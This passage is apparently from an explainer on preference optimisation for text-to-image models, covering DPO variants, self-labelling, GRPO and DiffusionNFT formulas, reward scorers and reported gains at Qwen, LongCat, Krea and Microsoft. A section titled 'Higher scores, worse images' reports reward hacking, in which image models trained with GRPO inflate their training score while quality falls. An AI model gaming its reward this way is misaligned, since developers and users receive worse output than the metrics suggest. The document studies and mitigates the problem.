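| 5,000 human labels | 21.75 | 29.1% | 22.67 | 30.1% |

The ImageReward columns show how often each method had the highest-scoring image of the four, so equally good methods would each get 25%. DeDPO kept a clear lead over naive mixing on this measure. But its PickScore lead on SD1.5 fell from 0.20 with filtered pairs to 0.06 without filtering, and on PixArt-Σ it was only 0.01. DeDPO therefore doesn't need the filter to beat naive mixing, though filtering apparently affects the size of its PickScore lead.

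### Labels from the model itself

A developer can also use the model in training as the labeller instead of a judge. Diffusion-DPO makes this easy because the model's denoising errors already imply a preference between any two images. But the model may then reinforce its own mistakes.

DeDPO's correction offers little protection when the model supplies its own labels. Training on the human-labelled pairs teaches the model to agree with those labels, so the differences between its labels and the human ones shrink towards zero, even if it still misjudges other pairs. On SDXL, self-labelling with the correction gave a PickScore of 22.62, below the 22.83 with Qwen's labels. One remedy is to train the labeller on half of the human labels and use the other half for the correction. Pham and colleagues say this makes both steps noticeably worse when human labels are scarce.

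Semi-DPO, the method in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, starts its self-labelling with far more data: the 176,999 Pick-a-Pic pairs for which all five scorers agree with the human label. The model then chooses a winner for each remaining pair at each noise level, instead of applying one label to all levels, so one image can win at the noisy steps that determine layout and the other at the steps that determine detail. The confidence required for a label to count also varies with the noise level, because the model's accuracy does.

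PickScore rose from 21.49 after the initial training to 21.89 after one round of self-labelling and 21.95 after two. ImageReward rose from 0.57 to 0.80 and then 0.82. Both scorers had helped to choose the initial pairs, so part of the rise may be due to that selection. MPS, which was not used in the selection, also rose, from 13.04 to 13.51. Self-labelling can work when the starting set is large and consistent, but these scores can't be compared directly with DeDPO's because the training sets differ so much.

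Language-model researchers have succeeded with smaller starting sets. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee et al., 2026) uses labelled pairs to find a reward threshold that separates good answers from bad ones, then applies it to single answers that nobody has compared. Training relies mostly on the labelled pairs at first and gradually shifts to the uncompared answers. With 1% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset for chatbots, the method beat strong alternatives trained on 10%.

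Semi-DPO discards any human label that conflicts with a scorer, which removes careless choices along with informative ones. But DeDPO estimates its judge's errors only from pairs on which the judge and a person disagree, so a careless human label does more damage than in Semi-DPO. With a weight of 2, if the judge has labelled a pair correctly with full confidence, a single mistaken human click changes the target from 1 to −1.

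## What makers of released image models do

Most of the experiments so far retrained older public models on Pick-a-Pic or on a few thousand pairs. Companies that release new image models use several of the same methods with their own labels, but publish less detail. Since 2025, several have also used a training stage in which the model generates images and a scorer or multimodal judge grades them immediately.

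Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) is an early case. Karthik and colleagues, who developed RankDPO, report that its makers tuned SD3-Medium with DPO on three million human preferences. This count is second-hand, and it doesn't identify the annotators or the question they answered. If it is right, the dataset was more than three times the size of Pick-a-Pic v2. The labels would cost $150,000 at five cents each, or $12,000 at Rapidata's current price.

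### Human labels in Qwen-Image and LongCat-Image

*Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes three stages after pretraining: SFT, DPO on a relatively large set of pairs, and a smaller stage of group comparisons, explained below. Human taste influences the model before any preference pairs exist, because the team required the SFT images to be clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic.

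For the DPO stage, annotators picked the best and worst of several images made for the same prompt from different random noise, or rejected the whole set. Some prompts came with a reference image, which could serve as the winner. Annotators then marked the worst output as the loser if it differed greatly from the reference. The loss is Diffusion-DPO with velocity errors, as for other flow models.

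Picking the best and worst images in a set is efficient because one look gives the pair with the widest gap, where people are least likely to disagree. The Qwen team don't state how many pairs they collected, how many people labelled them, or whether "best" meant the most attractive image or the one closest to the prompt.

According to *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), an annotation team scored six images per prompt from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between them. The developers dropped every image rated 3 and paired those rated 4 or 5 with those rated 1 or 2. If six images score 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, this leaves at most four of the fifteen possible pairs, each with a gap of at least two points. A prompt whose images all score 4 or 5 yields no pairs, so training concentrates on prompts where the model sometimes fails. The developers say that DPO significantly reduced the rate of bad images,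 but they give no figure.

### Krea 2: synthetic pairs, then human ones

Krea 2 dates from June 2026. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes pretraining, a "midtraining" stage on selected image sources, supervised fine-tuning on a small hand-picked set, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. An optional last stage trains the model to generate images in fewer steps.

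Preference optimisation begins with a large number of synthetic pairs, most of which include at least one image from the model in training. Lee and colleagues compare their approach to delta learning, a language-model technique that pairs the outputs of a stronger and a weaker model, so developers can guess in advance which output is better. Lee and colleagues then calibrate their model by training it only on human labels, all from people in the company who know its strengths, weaknesses and quirks. These labellers may notice faults that a stranger would miss, but a small in-house group has a narrower range of tastes than thousands of app users.

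Lee and colleagues ran into a known weakness of DPO. With several mixtures of preference data, the model became less likely to produce the winning images, not just the losing ones, as Yang and colleagues had found with SIPO. It also drifted from what it had learned in pretraining, and its images developed fine-grained artifacts late in training. Their remedy, STPO, modifies the DPO loss and adds an auxiliary loss. They don't give STPO's formula, the number of pairs or a list of the questions annotators answered, and they don't explain how winners were selected in the synthetic pipeline.

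### Comparing images within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that became popular with language models. The image model generates a group of images for one prompt, and a scorer or judge gives each image a reward R. Training then compares each reward with the group's average:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

A is the image's advantage. If four images score 8, 6, 5 and 5, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.2, so the advantages are 1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Training makes the denoising steps that produced the best image more probable and those that produced the last two less probable. As in D3PO, the judgement of the finished image applies to every step.

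This requires a probability for each step, which a flow model's deterministic sampler can't supply. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO solve the problem by adding noise during sampling. In the form given by Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, a step of size h from time t towards the finished image becomes

x_(t−h) = x_t − h [ v + (s² / 2t) n ] + s √h ε, with n = x_t + (1 − t) v

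where v is the predicted velocity, s sets the amount of added noise, and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The quantity n is the model's estimate of the starting noise. The sampler removes a little more of it than usual to make room for the fresh noise, so the image has about the right total amount of noise at each time.

In the earlier example of a flow model's path, a pixel started at −1 and ended at 0.5. Halfway, its value was −0.25 and its velocity −1.5, so n is −1. With h = 0.1, the ordinary sampler always moves the pixel to −0.10. With s = 0.5, the new sampler draws the next value from a Gaussian centred on −0.075 with a standard deviation of 0.16, and every possible value has a probability density that the training can raise or lower. (The Qwen-Image report prints the same formula after defining t in the opposite direction, so its equations don't fit together as written.)

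For each step, training computes the ratio ρ of the step's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated the images. The objective is the average of ρA, with a limit on how much it can gain from moving ρ away from 1. Once a good image's step has become more probable by a set margin, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. The Qwen-Image team add a KL penalty, which for these Gaussian steps is a multiple of the squared difference between the velocities that the trained and reference models predict.

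### Why DPO often comes first

The Qwen team say they use DPO before GRPO because it takes less compute. DPO works on pairs collected in advance, so it scales easily, and they reserve GRPO for small, fine-grained refinements. A DPO update needs four predictions per pair. In *Seeing What Matters*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with 12 images per prompt and 8 sampling steps per image, which takes 96 passes through the network before training on that prompt can begin.

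Starting from a better model also makes the groups more useful. If all 12 images fail in the same way, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. Lee and colleagues therefore drop prompts that are consistently too hard or already too easy, or give them less weight.

A scorer or judge has to supply the rewards because each update needs grades for newly generated images. With 32 prompts per update and 12 images per prompt, 1,000 updates would require grades for 384,000 images. If people graded them, the computers would sit idle after each batch until the last grade arrived. Training did pause for human grading in the wine-glass experiment, but that involved one prompt and 128 pairs per batch. In a general model, human judgement usually enters earlier, through the data used to train the scorer.

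Not every developer includes DPO. Microsoft's *Mage-Flow* (2026), published in July, describes a model with 4 billion parameters that goes from SFT straight to DiffusionNFT and then to distillation into a four-step version. DiffusionNFT also learns from scores of the model's own images, so it needs no preference pairs. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't need step probabilities either. It adds noise to the finished image, as in ordinary training, and minimises

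L = r ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) ‖v⁻ − v‖²

where v is now the true velocity and r is the image's advantage, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the simplest setting, v⁺ is the current model's prediction and v⁻ is its mirror image around the old model's prediction. Suppose the old model predicted 1.0 and the true velocity is 1.2. For the best possible image (r = 1), the loss is lowest when the model predicts 1.2. For the worst (r = 0), it is lowest at 0.8, and for an average one (r = 0.5) at 1.0, which means no change. A bad image thus pushes the model away by a limited amount, whereas in Diffusion-DPO the loser's error can rise indefinitely.

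The Mage team credit this stage with better prompt-following, text rendering and aesthetic quality. They applied it to data selected to improve particular abilities.

### What the scorers reward

For Qwen-Image-2.0, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned multimodal models into three scorers for image generation. The alignment scorer first checks whether the requested objects are present in the right number, then checks their attributes, positions, and finally actions and poses. An image that fails the most important checks gets a low score however well it does on the rest. They trained the aesthetic scorer on people's ratings of images, from 1 to 5, for quality (such as lighting, colour balance and texture) and for fidelity (such as correct structure and no artificial smoothing).

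The portrait scorer rewards realistic skin and hair, correct anatomy and attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues found that common scorers favour attractive faces without being designed to. Here the developers made attractiveness an explicit goal and focused the annotators' instructions on it. A user who wants an ordinary-looking person may have to work against this training.

Krea 2's reinforcement learning uses separate rewards for aesthetics, prompt-following, text rendering, and structure. For prompt-following, a judge checks the image against a list of requirements drawn from the prompt instead of giving one overall score. The aesthetic scorer, which drives most of the training, learned from pairwise preferences.

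### Higher scores, worse images

In their study of text-to-image reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues define reward hacking as a model getting worse at the real goal because it was trained on an imperfect reward. GRPO is prone to this because the model keeps generating new images and moving towards whatever the scorer rates highly, even when the rating is wrong.

Ni and colleagues provide a small but clear example. They trained FLUX.1-dev with DanceGRPO to raise its HPSv2.1 score, then checked it with two other scorers:

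| Model | HPSv2.1 (used in training) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.312 | 22.70 | 1.150 |
| After DanceGRPO | 0.320 | 22.60 | 1.039 |
| After their own method | 0.332 | 22.83 | 1.188 |

DanceGRPO improved the score it trained on and lowered the other two. By PickScore's formula, about 47 people in 100 would prefer the trained model's image, so the damage is slight. The team had an interest in a weak result for DanceGRPO, since they were proposing a replacement. Theirs gives different parts of an image different shares of the advantage. (They call it ViPO, but it has no connection with the ViPO dataset.)

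Chen and colleagues, who developed RealAlign, found that versions of SD3.5-Medium trained on rewards scored higher on HPSv3 and another preference scorer but produced more uniform styles, as measured by a benchmark's style score. On SD1.5, they found that methods trained on pairs often made images smoother or reduced their texture without consistently improving realism. Training on fixed pairs therefore doesn't prevent such losses. However, their texture measure mainly detects sharp local contrast, and some of the lost contrast may have been noise.

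Training Krea 2 only on aesthetics and prompt-following led to pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text. General multimodal judges often missed these faults, as GPT-4o missed the cut-off wine glasses. Lee and colleagues report this from experience and give no error rates.

The formula for the advantage can make this worse. If four images score 5.01, 5.00, 5.00 and 4.99, the best one gets an advantage of 1.4, almost as large as the 1.6 in the earlier example. Differences this small may be noise in the scorer, but dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns them into a full-sized update. Xu's and Lee's teams select prompts partly by how much the rewards vary within a group, which should reduce this problem.

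### How developers limit the damage

Krea addressed the malformed hands with a separate scorer trained to detect structural errors. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026) turns the same idea into a procedure. The researchers trained FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4 on rewards for human preference, faithfulness to the prompt and keeping to its constraints. They then examined how the best resulting model had exploited those rewards, designed new rewards against each fault, and trained a second model with these added. They also had GPT-5.4 compare the results to test whether the gains carried over to another judge.

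A reward for variety can counter uniform style. Krea trains a language model to expand users' short prompts into detailed ones, partly by reinforcement learning on the resulting images. The language model tended to write prompts that produced images in one safe style that scored well, so Lee and colleagues added a reward for differences between the images in a group. Variety quickly collapsed when they reduced the weight of this reward too far during training, so they had to keep it active throughout. They describe using the reward only for the prompt expander, not for the image model.

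Classifier-free guidance also affects how much variety survives, but the two companies disagree about how to use it. Xu and colleagues use it only to generate the images. They show samples in which using it in both image generation and the training update eventually ruined the images, while using it in neither gradually erased styles and knowledge of the world. Lee's team at Krea leaves it out of the whole stage and reports fast improvement, but mentions experiments without giving their results.

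### Single scores or comparisons

The developers mostly chose single scores for reinforcement learning, although a judge that compares two images directly might avoid some of the noise in separate scores. *Think Before You Score* (2026) gives two reasons for scoring images separately. If a judge's answer changes when the images swap places, the same pair gets contradictory rewards, and the number of comparisons rises quickly as groups grow. Scoring 12 images separately takes 12 judgements, while comparing every pair takes 66, or 132 in both orders. The paper's method still uses pairwise preferences to train its scorer, which then grades one image at a time.

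Krea tried both a multimodal judge given two images and a Bradley–Terry scorer trained on human preference pairs, and reached the same compromise. The judge could make better use of its reasoning ability, but the scorer was simpler, faster and free of position bias.

Xu and colleagues replaced pairs with absolute ratings in the scorer's training data too. They argue that a rating records how good an image is, not just whether it is better than another. Their samples from the image model trained with the rating-based scorer had finer texture and fewer artifacts.

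Xu and colleagues present this as a test of the label format alone, but the annotators also had different instructions. Those who compared pairs had to consider the match to the prompt first, then distortions, texture and aesthetic appeal, in that order. Those who gave ratings judged only quality and fidelity, on images whose prompts came from portrait photographs. Xu and colleagues argue that good modern images usually match the prompt and have no distortions, so annotators comparing pairs would mostly be judging texture and appeal anyway. The better texture could still be due to the questions or the prompts as much as to the use of ratings, and the published comparison consists of example images, without measurements.

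### Measured gains

The Qwen-Image team report GenEval scores before and after applying both DPO and GRPO. The total rose from 0.87 to 0.91, with the largest gain in relative position, from 0.76 to 0.87. They don't report the two stages separately or name the reward model used for GRPO. The overall gain is weak evidence by itself because GenEval's detector makes errors larger than four points on some recent generators.

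The team's human evaluation, AI Arena, is much larger, with more than 200 evaluators and at least 10,000 blind comparisons per model. Qwen-Image came third, about 30 Elo points behind the leader, which means the leader should win about 54% of direct comparisons between the two. But the ranking compares finished models, so it can't show how much the preference labels contributed.

*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (May 2026) reported better texture and realism after reinforcement learning, based on visual inspection. Xu and colleagues later reported that the trained model scored 78 Elo points above the base model in a text-to-image arena, which corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons between the two. Its score on Qwen-Image-Bench rose by 2.61 points to 57.84. These gains reflect the combined effect of all the rewards and a final stage that merges the image-generation and editing models.

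Krea's main published result is that the complete model ranked among the top ten on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Sangwu Lee also spoke about the training at a conference, but according to AI Engineer's write-up, *Training Krea 2 for creative exploration* (2026), he gave neither a reward formula nor a measured improvement. His evidence that competing models lack variety included four similar orange skulls from ChatGPT's image generator beside four varied ones from Krea 2. The images illustrate his point, but Krea chose the prompt.

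Another measure of the gain is how many attempts the base model would need to match the trained one. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (November 2026) applies this measure to public Flow-GRPO models, using a picker to choose the best of several images from the base model. For a model trained on the GenEval reward, the test prompts were harder than the training prompts, but they had the same template wording and used objects that GenEval's detector can recognise, which favours the trained model. For a model trained to draw text, half of the 200 prompts required longer text than it had seen in training. The GenEval-trained model uses exactly as much compute per image as the base model, so each extra attempt the base model needs is compute saved, to be weighed against the compute used in training.
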